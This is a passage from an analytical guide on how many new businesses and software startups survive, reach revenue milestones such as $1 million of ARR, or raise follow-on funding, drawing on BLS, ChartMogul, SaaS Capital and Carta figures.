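| 1 | Year to March 2024 | 77.9% |
| 2–5 | Year to March 2019 | 65.3% |
| 6–10 | March 2013 | 68.6% |

Multiplying the three gives 34.9%, almost the same as the 34.7% for the 2013 cohort alone. The newer businesses did slightly worse in their first year and slightly better in the next four, so the differences nearly cancelled out. For an outcome as stable as survival, a founder could have used the 2013 cohort alone.

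Joining helps more when rates are moving steadily in one direction. Cancer researchers use a version called period analysis, which takes the hazard for every year after diagnosis from the same recent calendar period. *Up-to-date survival curves of children with cancer by period analysis* (Brenner, 2003) tested it on American children diagnosed in 1985–1989, using only data available by the end of 1989. The newest cohort with ten full years of history gave ten-year survival rates 10.2 to 13.5 percentage points too low, because treatment had improved since. The period analysis estimates were 0.6 to 3.5 points too low. Startups have no trend as steady as improving cancer treatment, so the gain for them is probably smaller.

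Joining cohorts assumes that new companies that survive their early years will then close at the same rates as older companies did. This fails if something merely postpones closures. Suppose 20% of the companies still open used to close in each of the first two years, so that 64% survived both. Investors then provide more money, and only 10% of a new cohort close in year one, but the companies that the extra money kept open all close in year two. Two-year survival is still 64%, but the joined estimate, which uses the old closure rate for year two, is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Brenner discusses the same risk for treatments that delay deaths without curing anyone, and found no sign of it in the childhood cancer data.

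Revenue milestones can mislead in a similar way. Poyar found that ChartMogul customers that began selling in 2023 were 50% more likely than older cohorts to reach $1 million of ARR within six months. If the newer companies are only reaching $1 million sooner, adding the older cohorts' later successes to their early ones would count some successes twice.

The rates also have to describe the same kind of company and the same event. All three rates in the table come from the Bureau's records of workplaces with paid staff. Multiplying a first-year rate for Carta's customers by the later rates in the table would give a result that applies to neither group.

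## How many new businesses survive

About half of new American workplaces with paid staff are still open after five years, and about a third after ten. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year* uses federal payroll records rather than data on the loan marketplace's own customers. Its figures run to March 2025 and imply survival rates of 77.9% after one year, 51.4% after five and 34.7% after ten. These rates change slowly, and the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy (2026) gives similar averages for 1994–2022, with 49.2% surviving five years and 33.9% surviving ten.

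WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that 45.2% of Florida workplaces opened in the year to March 2021 lasted five years, compared with 49.4% of those opened a year earlier. Much of the difference probably arose in the first year. The Bureau's *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) shows that one-year survival in the South Atlantic region, which includes Florida, fell from 80.6% to 76.7% between the same two cohorts. One-year survival also fell in seven of the other eight regions, so the national five-year rate for March 2026 may well be lower.

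### How the Bureau counts

Most American employers report their staff numbers every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics links these reports into a history of each workplace. Its *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) defines a birth as the first time a workplace has someone on the payroll in the last month of a quarter, and a death as four quarters in a row with nobody. New workplaces are small, and the 323,000 born in the first quarter of 2026 averaged about three jobs each.

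In the survival tables, a workplace survives if it has staff each March. A business whose founder lets the last employee go and carries on alone therefore counts as closed, and so normally does a startup whose buyer moves the staff into its own offices. The count also includes new branches of old chains, but this matters less than it might, since Fairlie notes that early survival rates for workplaces and for whole firms have historically been very similar.

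The March test causes a larger problem at the start of the curve. The tables include only businesses that last until their first March, as Jeanfreau (2025) points out in *Establishment Turnover in Utah*, so they miss a workplace that opens in June and closes in December. By their first March, the businesses that are counted have been open for about six months on average. Knaup, in *Characteristics of Survival*, followed American workplaces that opened in the second quarter of 1998 and found that 13% were gone within six months.

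If about 13% of new workplaces are missing from the tables, a published five-year survival rate of 50.6% becomes about 44% (0.87 × 50.6) when counted from the first payroll. This adjustment is rough, but an older count that began at birth also found lower survival. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) covered only new firms with a single location and found that about 44% of those born in 1998 were open four years later. The 2001 recession also lowered that figure. The lower rate is more suitable for founders who are about to hire their first employee, while the published curve suits those who have had staff for a year.

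### The risk in each year

The three rates in the LendingTree analysis come from three different cohorts, so dividing one by another doesn't give the risk for a particular group of companies. A single cohort with a full ten years of history is better for that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the survival rate in every year for the March 2013 cohort, both for all industries and for the information sector, which includes software publishers.

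| Age in years | All industries: still open | Closed during the year | Information: still open | Closed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | 63.5% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | 55.7% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | 49.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | 44.3% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 42.8% | 8.4% | 36.8% | 8.2% |
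| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% | 33.7% | 8.4% |
| 9 | 37.6% | 5.8% | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 7.6% |

The "closed during the year" columns are the hazard rates (in year ten, 2.9 / 37.6, or 7.7%). The hazard rate falls by more than half in the first five years and then mostly stays between 6% and 8%. Information businesses have a noticeably higher hazard rate until about year six, after which it is close to that of other businesses.

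The yearly risk of closing falls for businesses that stay open. In the SBA averages, about 75% of the workplaces that reached ten years also reached fifteen, which implies a risk of between 5% and 6% a year. People often get this backwards. LendingTree, for example, writes that failure rates increase over time and that surviving "really gets tough" after the ten-year mark. The share of a cohort that has ever closed does increase over time, but only because closures add up.

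Forecasting the survival of an existing company requires a conditional survival rate, which is the chance of reaching a later age given that the company has reached its present one. This equals the share of businesses that reach the later age divided by the share that reach the present age. In the 2013 cohort, 61.4% of workplaces were open at three years and 34.7% at ten, so 56.5% of those open at three years (34.7 / 61.4) were still open at ten. The chance of lasting five more years rose with age, from 50.6% for a new workplace to 58.7% for a one-year-old, 65.0% for a three-year-old and 68.6% for a five-year-old.

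The founder of the eighteen-month-old software company might want to know whether it will exist in two years. In the information sector, 74% of one-year-old workplaces and 78% of two-year-old workplaces lasted two more years, so the chance is roughly three in four, provided the company has had an employee for most of its life. By comparison, 13% of ChartMogul's customers reached $1 million of ARR within three years of first revenue. Most companies that stay open don't get near $1 million in that time.

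### Why the risk falls

One explanation for the falling hazard is that businesses get better with age, as they find regular customers, learn what to charge and build up some cash. The other is that the weak ones close first. The hazard would then fall even if no business improved, because the survivors were stronger from the start.

A simple model shows that the second explanation alone could account for the survival figures. Suppose a quarter of new workplaces have a 60% chance of closing each year, the rest have a 7.5% chance, and these chances never change. After one year, 79.4% would still be open, compared with 79.6% of the actual 2013 cohort. The modelled and actual figures are 61.0% and 61.4% after three years, 51.0% and 50.6% after five, and 34.4% and 34.7% after ten. The model is also within one point at every age in between.

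The model has three numbers chosen to fit the survival curve, and a model in which every business starts out equally risky and steadily learns could fit just as well. So nobody can tell from a survival curve alone which of the two explanations is correct.

WFTV reports that the Florida workplaces opened in the year to March 2021 had an average of 3.7 workers at opening, and that those still open five years later had an average of 7.6. Some of the survivors must have grown, because the closure of smaller workplaces can't explain the whole increase. The full cohort of 75,380 workplaces started with about 279,000 workers, and the 34,036 survivors had about 259,000 five years later. If no survivor had grown, the 41,344 workplaces that closed would have started with at most about 20,000 workers, or half a worker each, but each needed at least one to be counted. Growth doesn't necessarily make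 a business safer, however, and one that has doubled its payroll has more to lose when a large customer leaves.

The difference matters most to a founder whose company stays open on money that doesn't come from customers. If the risk of closing falls with age because businesses learn, three years of experience help however the founder funded them. If it falls because weak businesses close first, surviving three years is a good sign only for a company that would have closed if it were weak. In the model, the weak group shrinks from 25% of the cohort to under 3% of those open after three years, but only because weak businesses have to close when they run short of money. That doesn't apply to a business whose founder has covered three years of losses from savings, or to one funded by investors, which the section on exits covers. Founders of both kinds should probably expect a higher risk than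 the table gives for their company's age.

### Industry

Industry makes a moderate difference. After ten years, 17 of the 19 industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the 2013 cohort had survival rates between 29% and 46%. This selection includes the two outside that range:

| Industry | Open after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Share of five-year survivors that reached ten |
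|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 87.5% | 66.2% | 50.5% | 76% |
| Retail | 84.2% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 72% |
| Construction | 76.0% | 53.9% | 40.1% | 74% |
| Accommodation and food services | 82.5% | 55.3% | 38.2% | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 82.7% | 55.1% | 35.7% | 65% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 77.0% | 46.3% | 30.9% | 67% |
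| Information | 74.9% | 44.3% | 29.1% | 66% |
| Mining, quarrying, oil and gas | 79.4% | 40.2% | 24.5% | 61% |

In LendingTree's figures, 14.7% of new workplaces in accommodation and food services closed in their first year, one of the lowest rates of any industry, despite restaurants' reputation for closing quickly. The rate in information, which includes software, was 28.4%. Construction's first-year rate was almost as high, but its ten-year survival rate was well above average.

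It is less clear why the information sector does so poorly. LendingTree's analyst, Matt Schulz, suggests that it is cheap to enter and therefore crowded. But he blames high entry costs for the results in professional services, the next-worst industry, so neither explanation is worth much. The information sector also groups newspapers and film companies with software publishers. A software company that mostly does custom work for clients would usually be classified under professional services, where survival rates are only slightly better.

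Founders can look up survival rates for their industry nationally, or for their state, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Establishment Age and Survival Data*. It has no tables for individual industries within a state, such as information companies in California.

State tables can be hard to interpret. In LendingTree's figures, Washington had the lowest first-year closure rate of any state, at 17.5%, but also the highest five-year closure rate, at 57.8%. The two rates come from different cohorts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Axios also ranked Washington last for five-year survival among workplaces that opened a year earlier. This odd pattern could as easily reflect how the state keeps its records as how its businesses are doing. A founder in Seattle would do better to use the national rate for their industry.

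### Recessions

Starting in a recession lowers the odds, mostly in the first few years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that one-year survival was generally lowest for workplaces born in 2001 and 2008. The worst figure for any region between 1994 and 2022 was 71.4%, in the South Atlantic states in 2008. Jeanfreau compared three cohorts in Utah:

| Utah cohort | Open after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
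|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 77.6% | 61.3% | 49.2% |
| 2008 | 71.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% |
| 2017 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 51.0% |

Jeanfreau concludes that the 2008 cohort's disadvantage continued over time. Its survival rate was still lower than the 2017 cohort's after five years, but the gap had narrowed to about 9 percentage points from a peak of nearly 16 at three years. Of the 2008 businesses that reached their third year, 85% reached their fifth, compared with 80% for 2004 and 78% for 2017.

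The recession may have produced this pattern by closing weak businesses early. Economic conditions at the time could also explain it on their own, because the 2008 cohort's fourth and fifth years fell in the recovery, while the 2004 cohort's fell in the recession and the 2017 cohort's began with the pandemic. Three cohorts in one state are too few to show which explanation is right. Under either one, a founder whose company has survived a recession has no reason to lower their estimate of its later chances because of that recession.

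### Businesses with no staff

All of these figures leave out businesses with no employees. Including them lowers five-year survival to 33% in a 2022 study of tax records by Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues. An early version of the study reported much lower survival, 41% after two years and 20% after five, but the 2022 figure is the one to use.

The size of that revision is a reason to treat the figures with caution, though. Survival is hard to define for a business with no staff or premises. A consultant who earns nothing one year and has clients again the next could count as one continuous business, or as a closure followed by a new start.

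The 33% survival rate is lower than the 46% for new employers mostly because it also counts businesses without employees. If 11% of new businesses are employers and 46% of those survive, about 31% of the other 89% must survive to bring the total to 33%. This is approximate because some employers started without staff. The owner of a side business can drop it as soon as something better turns up, with nobody to lay off and often no lease to pay.

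Which of the two rates suits a founder therefore depends on how the company operates. Two people working full-time on a product with their savings at stake don't fit either group well. They are more committed than the typical freelancer but have no employees yet. A rate between 31% and 46% would be reasonable for them.

International comparisons have the same difficulty. In *Business Demography*, a yearly series from Britain's Office for National Statistics, around 40% of businesses in recent cohorts survived five years. That is lower than the American rate, but the British series also includes some businesses with no employees, because it counts those registered for value-added tax as well as those with a payroll. First-year survival is about 90%, much higher than the American rate, because the British series counts a business as surviving its first year if it was active at any time in the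 following calendar year. A shop that opened in November and closed in January would count as a survivor. The early part of the British curve therefore can't be compared with the American one, and even the five-year figures don't measure quite the same thing.

### Closure and failure

The payroll records behind these statistics don't include the reason a workplace closed. The owner may have gone bankrupt, retired, sold the business or taken a better job, but headlines usually call every closure a failure.

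In *Redefining Business Success* (2003), Brian Headd, an economist at the SBA's Office of Advocacy, used a Census Bureau survey that asked owners of closed businesses whether the business had been successful when it closed. About a third said it had. If the same share held for the 2013 cohort, of which 49% had closed within five years, about 16% of all the workplaces would have closed as successes, and the failure rate would be about 33% rather than 49%.

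That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because owners of closed businesses are hard to find and may not want to answer. Suppose researchers write to 1,000 of them and 600 reply, of whom 200, or a third, say they were successful. The true share is 20% if all 400 who didn't reply had failed, and 40% if half of them had succeeded. Owners who lost their savings seem less likely to reply than those who sold up happily, so the true share is probably below a third, but nobody knows by how much.

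The answers also depend on what each owner meant by "successful". The owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey gave their own businesses very good odds, and owners that optimistic may also be generous when they look back. Still, even 20% would be too many to ignore. Even if half of all businesses close within five years, it doesn't follow that half of all founders end up ruined.

Treating every survivor as a success is also a mistake. The Bureau's tables record whether a workplace has staff and how many, but not whether it makes a profit, and the unemployment insurance records leave out self-employed owners' incomes. Suppose two founders could each earn $120,000 a year in a job, but instead run small software businesses that pay them $35,000 a year. One continues for ten years, and the other closes the business after two and takes the job. The first founder has given up $850,000 in pay and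 counts as a survivor, while the second has given up $170,000 and counts as a closure.

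## How many companies reach a given revenue

About a quarter of software companies reach $1 million of ARR within five years of their first sale, and about one in ten reaches $10 million within ten years. These rates come from Poyar's 2025 study of ChartMogul's customers. Poyar's *The Path from $1M to $20M ARR* also includes a figure for $20 million from the same dataset.

| ARR reached | Time since first revenue | Share of companies |
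|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 year | 3.3% |
| $1 million | 3 years | 13.4% |
| $1 million | 5 years | 25.1% |
| $1 million | 10 years | Almost half |
| $10 million | 10 years | About 10% |
| $20 million | 10 years | 3.5% |
| $25 million | 10 years | 2.3% |

A founder can adjust these figures for the company's age. After one year, 96.7% of companies are still below $1 million. In the next two years, 10.1% of the original group reach that level, and in the next four, 21.8% do. So a company still below $1 million after a year has about a 10% chance of reaching it by the end of year three and a 23% chance by the end of year five. The founder with $150,000 at eighteen months probably has a better chance, because the group includes companies with almost no revenue.

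### How far to trust the curve

Time is measured from first revenue, so the data exclude companies that never charged anyone. If a third of software startups never find a paying customer, the three-year rate for all software startups is about 9% instead of 13.4%. The difference matters only to founders who don't have customers yet.

The ten-year figures are the least reliable, partly because they cover only companies that started charging in about 2016 or earlier. They are also suspiciously high. Only 29% of the information-sector workplaces that opened in the year to March 2013 were still open ten years later, yet almost half of ChartMogul's companies reached $1 million over a similar period. Some companies reach $1 million and then close, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

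More likely, many companies that failed early never became ChartMogul customers. The records go back more than a decade, so some companies probably imported several years of billing history when they signed up, and they had already survived those years. Suppose 1,000 companies start charging in the same year and 250 of them reach $1 million within ten years. If 500 of the others close before signing up for a metrics service, the service has records of only the remaining 500, and the success rate appears to be 50% instead of 25%.

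The uncertainty about customers who leave ChartMogul also matters more here, because many more will have left after ten years than after three. If 40% of the companies left before reaching $1 million and the study dropped them, a reported rate of 48% would mean that only 29% of all the companies are known to have reached it. Both problems affect the three-year and five-year rates less, so those rates are better for planning.

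In ChartMogul's 2023 report on about 2,200 businesses, the share reaching $10 million within ten years was 13%, compared with about 10% in the 2025 study. The samples differ in size and starting years, but the gap could also be due to chance. If 300 companies were old enough to count, for example, the 95% confidence interval around a rate of 10% would be about 7% to 14%.

On the curve, 25.1% of companies reached $1 million within five years and almost half within ten, so roughly half of those that succeeded took more than five years. This doesn't fit Poyar's statement that companies which reach $1 million usually take two to five years. The 2023 report's median of two years and nine months is also too short, because the report covers companies that had already reached $1 million, some of which had started recently. A company that began charging in 2021 could be included only if it had reached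 $1 million in about two years, so slower companies from that year were left out. A founder with $600,000 of ARR in year six is therefore not unusually late.

### From one threshold to the next

As with survival rates, dividing one share by another gives the chance of getting from a lower threshold to a higher one. Taking "almost half" as 48%:

- From $1 million to $10 million: 10 / 48, or about 21%
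- From $10 million to $20 million: 3.5 / 10, or 35%
- From $20 million to $25 million: 2.3 / 3.5, or about 66%

The chances improve mainly because the steps get smaller, from tenfold growth for the first to 25% growth for the last.

These ratios are also too low for a company that reaches a threshold early, because both shares use the same ten-year window. A company that reaches $1 million in year three has seven years left to reach $10 million, but one that gets there in year nine has only one and will almost certainly count as a failure. Some of these late companies will reach $10 million after the window closes, in year twelve or fifteen. Out of 100 companies, about 25 reach $1 million in the first five years and another 23 in the next five. If nearly all of the ten that reach $10 million come from the first group, the chance of reaching it within ten years is close to 40% for early companies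 and close to zero for late ones, compared with 21% for the two groups combined.

A better method is to track companies from the date each one passes the lower threshold and count how many reach the higher one within, say, five years. Poyar partly does this by comparing companies that reached $20 million with those that still hadn't at least three years after passing $1 million. The median company in the successful group passed $1 million in June 2019 and $20 million in September 2023, more than four years later. So three years is too soon to conclude that a company has stalled, and some companies in the other group may still reach $20 million.

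### Why growth slows

Growth tends to slow as revenue rises, but founders often project revenue by assuming that the current growth rate will continue. The companies that reached $20 million were growing by 16.7% a month when they passed $1 million. At that rate, they would have reached $20 million in about 19 months, but they took over four years, and by the end their growth had fallen to 5.1% a month. The companies that didn't reach $20 million were growing by 8.7% a month at $1 million. At that rate, they would have reached $20 million in three years, but the median company in that group still hadn't done so after more than five.

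Part of this slowdown comes from measuring growth just as a company passes a threshold. A company is more likely to pass $1 million in an unusually good month than in a bad one, so its growth in that month overstates the trend. In ChartMogul's 2023 figures, the median business grew by only 2% to 2.5% a month at every size.

The rest has a simple cause, which is that cancellations grow with the company. Net revenue retention is what a group of customers pays a year later, after upgrades and cancellations, as a share of what it pays now. Poyar, in *The AI churn wave*, found a median of 82% for companies selling subscription software to businesses, so a typical one has to replace 18% of its revenue every year before it can grow at all. If it also wins the same amount of new business each year, its revenue approaches a ceiling:

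ceiling = new revenue won each year / (1 − net revenue retention)

A company that wins $150,000 of new ARR a year and retains 82% of its existing ARR each year will level off at about $830,000 (150,000 / 0.18) and never reach $1 million. With the same retention, a company at $1 million would have to win $680,000 of new ARR to grow by 50% in a year, and a company at $10 million would have to win $6.8 million. Keeping the same percentage growth therefore requires new sales to grow as fast as the company.

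ChartMogul's *The Slow Decay of Growth (and how to avoid it)* measures growth endurance, which is one year's growth rate divided by the previous year's. The data cover more than 700 private software companies that had at least $10,000 in monthly recurring revenue and grew by at least 20% in 2024. Median growth endurance was 43%, so a company that grew by 65% in 2024 would typically have grown by 28% in 2025. Only 18% of the companies kept or improved their growth rate.

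| Growth in 2024 | Grew by less than 25% in 2025 | At least doubled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–49% | 54% | 4% |
| 50–74% | 46% | 5% |
| 75–99% | 38% | 8% |
| 100–149% | 32% | 19% |
| 150–199% | 29% | 24% |
| 200% or more | 33% | 36% |

Even among companies that had at least doubled in 2024, about a third grew by less than 25% the next year.

A revenue forecast depends heavily on how much of its growth rate a company keeps from year to year. If the founder's revenue doubled last year to $150,000 and keeps doubling, it will pass $1 million within three years. If each year's growth rate is 80% of the previous year's, which would put the company at the edge of the top quarter, it will take a little over four years. If each year's rate is 43% of the previous year's, which is the median, revenue will level off below $300,000.

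The last projection is probably too pessimistic. ChartMogul makes a similar one, applying 43% each year until growth falls to 5% in 2027. But the sample includes only companies that grew well in 2024. Some of them had a lucky year they were unlikely to repeat, and companies that recovered after a poor 2024 are left out. ChartMogul also notes that growth endurance was notably worse in 2025 than in 2024. It is therefore reasonable for a founder to use 43% to project next year's growth, but not to compound it over five years.

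A growth rate means little without the company's size, because even the fastest-growing large companies grow more slowly than the fastest-growing small ones. In 2023 figures from SaaS Capital (2024), which lends to subscription-software companies, a company with less than $1 million of ARR had to grow by 263% to be in the top tenth for its size. A company with more than $20 million had to grow by only 50%.

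Rapid growth at $1 million is also weaker evidence of later success than it appears. Of every 100 companies that reach $1 million, roughly 7 reach $20 million within the ten-year window (3.5 / 48). A quarter of the companies that stalled were growing by at least 20.1% a month at $1 million, which is about 23 of the other 93. Fewer than half of the companies that reached $20 million had been growing that fast, which is at most 3 or 4 of the 7. A company growing by 20% a month at $1 million therefore has no more than about a 13% chance of reaching $20 million, nearly twice the usual 7%.

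### Companies without outside investors

Self-funded companies grow more slowly than venture-backed ones, but ChartMogul found little difference until about $500,000 of annual recurring revenue (ARR). Its 2024 comparison used funding records from the data company Dealroom. Among companies that reached $1 million of ARR, the fastest quarter of self-funded ones took up to two years, about four months longer than the fastest quarter of venture-backed ones. The median time was a little over three years for self-funded companies and a little under three for venture-backed ones.

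It is hard to tell how much of the later gap is due to venture capital. Companies already growing fast find it easier to raise, as ChartMogul's founder points out, so investors would end up with faster-growing companies even if their money made no difference. The comparison also leaves out companies that never reached $1 million, so it doesn't show how likely a self-funded company is to get there. For a founder at $150,000, the comparison suggests that having no investors is not yet a good reason to lower the forecast.

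The gap is also modest among established companies. SaaS Capital surveyed more than 1,000 private companies that sell software to businesses for its *2026 Private B2B SaaS Company Growth Rate Benchmarks* (2026). Median growth in 2025 was 20% for self-funded companies and 25% for those with outside shareholders.

Both figures may be too high, because owners of shrinking companies probably tend not to answer surveys about growth. Only 7.3% of the companies in the survey reported flat or falling revenue, while billings fell at more than 35% of the 2,000-plus companies in Maxio's *B2B SaaS and AI Growth Remains Strong but Has Become More Selective* (2026). Billings can fall in a year because of when invoices go out, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

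### Ordinary businesses

The rates are much lower for new businesses in general. The Enterprise Research Centre's *The State of Small Business Britain* (2025) followed 325,811 British businesses that registered in 2020. By 2023, 47% were still operating, and 3,049 of these had reached £1 million in annual sales. The centre reports this as 2% of the survivors, which is 0.9% of all the businesses that started. Founders need the lower figure because they don't yet know whether their business will survive.

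The 0.9% and ChartMogul's 13.4% both cover three years, but they count different kinds of companies and measure them differently. The British figure includes plumbers, cafés and freelancers, most of whom never planned to reach £1 million. It counts the three years from registration, which may come long before the first sale, and £1 million is more than $1 million. It also uses a year's actual sales rather than ARR. Someone opening a consultancy or an online shop should start with an estimate much closer to 1% than to 13%.

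Passing £1 million in revenue doesn't usually lead to rapid growth. Only 7% of the British firms that had passed it had more than £3 million by 2023. The Enterprise Research Centre's *The State of Small Business Britain 2025* (2026) reports that just under 15% of small and medium-sized firms increased their sales every year from 2021 to 2024. The Centre's earlier research found that growth usually comes in short, unpredictable bursts.

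Businesses without employees are smaller still. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 29.8 million of them in 2022, with total receipts of $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each. In Britain, the *Longitudinal Small Business Survey 2024* found that sales had risen over the previous year at 27% of businesses with no employees and fallen at 32%.

For longer trends, the best American data measure staff instead of revenue. *Firm Growth and Stagnation in the United States* uses Census Bureau records of all private non-farm firms with employees. It counts an existing firm as high-growth if its yearly change in staff, divided by the average of the two years' staff numbers, is at least 0.8. A firm that grows from three employees to seven, an increase of 133%, just qualifies (4 / 5 = 0.8). The share of high-growth firms fell from 3.8% in 1978 to 2.0% in 2021, while the share of stagnant firms, whose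 staff numbers hardly changed, rose from 28% to 37%.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics of High Growth Firms (BDS-HG)* gives a much higher headline share of high-growth firms, which fell from just under 20% in 1978 to less than 13% in 2020. That share includes brand-new firms, which automatically count as high-growth because they started with no staff. For 2020, the Bureau also reports shares of just under 8% for firms aged one to five and 3.4% for those aged eleven or more. These can't be on the same basis as its 2% for all continuing firms, since an overall share could hardly be so far below the shares for both the youngest and the oldest. The downward trend is more reliable than any single level.

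This trend isn't a good reason for a software founder to lower a revenue forecast, because the information sector, which includes software, has had a strong rebound in high-growth firms since 2010. Software companies can also increase sales without hiring, and they may be doing so more often. Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* cites Carta figures showing that, among startups that make their first hire within a year, the average time to that hire has increased by nearly 49% since 2019.

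### AI-native companies

Companies built around an AI product have had the fastest starts in ChartMogul's data. Poyar found that they were three times as likely as software companies in general to reach $1 million of ARR within six months, and eight times as likely to reach $10 million within twelve months.

Both outcomes are still rare. Only 3.3% of all companies reached $1 million within a year. The share that did so within six months must be smaller, so three times that share is below 10%. Fewer than 1% of AI-native companies reached $10 million within a year.

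The eightfold figure also rests on very few companies. RB2B, a software firm whose newsletter covered the study, puts the overall chance of reaching $10 million in under a year at 1 in 1,000, which would be six or seven of the study's 6,525 companies. If 250 of the companies were AI-native, two successes among them would put their rate at eight times the overall rate, and three would put it at twelve times.

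The multiple of three for AI startups applies only to the first six months. An early lead can shrink if other companies catch up or customers leave, so it would be a mistake to triple the three-year rate of 13.4% and give an AI startup a 40% chance of reaching $1 million in that time.

AI-native companies lose customers quickly. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar examined about 200 of them and 2,700 conventional business software companies, and calculated 2025 retention for those with at least $250,000 of ARR. Median net revenue retention was 48% for AI-native companies and 82% for conventional ones. A company that wins $500,000 of new ARR a year would level off at about $2.8 million of ARR with 82% retention, but at about $960,000 with 48%.

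Price makes a large difference. Gross revenue retention, in the table below, counts only the revenue lost from existing customers and ignores any upgrades.

| Monthly price of the AI product | Gross revenue retention | Net revenue retention |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% |
| $50–$249 | 45% | 61% |
| Over $250 | 70% | 85% |

AI products that cost more than $250 a month retain revenue about as well as conventional business software, but a founder selling a $20-a-month AI app should expect to replace most of its revenue every year.

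The retention figures may exaggerate the problem, however. According to a comment on Growth Unhinged, Poyar's newsletter, the calculation averaged the last three months and converted the result to a yearly rate. If 40 of 100 new customers leave in their first three months and the rest stay all year, yearly retention is 60%, but converting the first three months to a yearly rate gives 0.6⁴, or 13%. Fast-growing companies have the most new customers, so this method understates their retention the most. The venture capital firm a16z argues for judging AI products from the third month, once casual users have mostly left.

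Customers who leave early still count toward annual recurring revenue while they are paying, so an AI company that reaches $1 million in month six could be well below it by month nine if sales slow down. Median gross retention for AI-native companies rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September. Nearly 10% of AI customers come back after cancelling. But ChartMogul's *Benchmark your SaaS growth* reports a 2026 finding that customers of conventional subscription software upgrade their plans nearly three times as often as customers of AI products.

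The best-known growth figures for AI companies come from a few startups selected for their success. *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from the venture capital firm Bessemer, divides fast-growing AI startups into two groups. "Supernovas" averaged $40 million of ARR in their first year and $125 million in their second. "Shooting stars" averaged $3 million in their first year and $103 million in their fourth. *The State of AI 2025* (2025), by one of Bessemer's investors, explains that the benchmarks come from 20 high-growth startups, including Perplexity and Cursor. The benchmarks show founders what an exceptional company looks like, but not how often one appears. Carta's *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* adds that many of the supernovas spend more on serving customers than those customers pay.

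More recent figures have the same problem. *Inside the AI economy* (2026), a talk by a Stripe executive, reports that revenue at the "top AI companies" grew by 120% in 2025 and by 175% so far in 2026. SaaStr (2026) reports that more than 80 AI-native companies have passed $100 million in ARR. This shows that reaching that level is possible, but the chance of doing so depends on how many companies tried.

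Stripe's figures for new companies are more useful because they aren't limited to successful companies. Carey's review covers 23,000 companies that incorporated through Stripe Atlas in 2025, 42% of which were building AI products. Their median revenue in the first six months was 39% higher than that of the previous year's companies. The increase was 18% at the 10th percentile and 52% at the 90th.

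Carey also reports that 56% more Atlas companies reached $100,000 in their first six months than in 2024. Some of that increase is because there were more companies. Total incorporations of the same kind in Delaware, where Atlas companies register, rose by 28%. If Atlas grew at the same pace, the share of its companies reaching $100,000 rose by about 22% (1.56 / 1.28). Founders starting now can reasonably expect somewhat faster early sales than the older ChartMogul cohorts had, but the Atlas companies are too young to show whether more of them will reach $1 million.

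## How many funded startups raise another round

Among Carta's American startup customers, 51% of those that raised a seed round in 2020 had raised a Series A by November 2025, compared with 24% of those that raised a seed round in 2022. These figures come from *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* (2025), for which Peter Walker, who runs Carta's data team, counted 13,466 seed-funded companies. The share for 2016–2018 was about 60%, but Walker thinks this is a little too high because Carta was young then and its customers were less typical.

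The 2020 companies had had two more years to raise, so it is fairer to compare cohorts at the same age.

| Seed round raised in | Series A within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2018 | – | 30.6% | 38% | – |
| Q1 2019 | – | – | – | 49.1% |
| Q3 2020 | – | 37.3% | At least 40% | – |
| Q1 2021 | – | 32.7% | – | – |
| 2022 | 4–5% | About 15% | About 25% | – |
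| Q3 2024 | 12.9% | – | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 10–11% | – | – | – |

Carta publishes these figures a few at a time, so the table combines several releases. The 2018 figures come from Carta's *VC Fund Performance* and Walker's *Getting From Seed to Series A Is Still Very Hard* (2024), and the 2019 figure comes from a summary by SaaStr. The 2020 figures come from Walker's *Has It Ever Been Harder to Get From Seed to Series A* (2024) and *Seed Graduation Depends Massively on When You Raised* (2024). The figures for early 2021 and late 2024 come from *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* (2025).

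The one-year rate of 12.9% for the third quarter of 2024 was the highest in three years, and Walker predicted in December 2025 that the 2025 cohorts would do better. But in a later podcast interview, Product Market Fit Show's *Q1 2026 w/Carta*, Walker put the rate for companies that raised in early 2025 at 10% to 11%. That is lower than 12.9%, but still at least double the 2022–2023 low of 4% to 5%.

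### Why Carta's releases disagree

Published figures for Carta's two-year rate for 2021 differ widely. Walker's *What Percent of Priced Seed Startups Make It to Series A* (2023) puts it at 17.6% for the year, but the table above has 32.7% for the first quarter.

Part of the gap comes from the months covered. The 17.6% includes seed rounds up to 8 November 2021, and companies that raised late in the year had less time to raise again before funding became scarce. But this can't explain the whole gap. If the rounds were spread evenly, the companies that raised after March would need a two-year rate of about 11.5% to bring the average down to 17.6%. The companies that raised in early 2022 had a rate of 15.4%, even though raising again was no easier for them.

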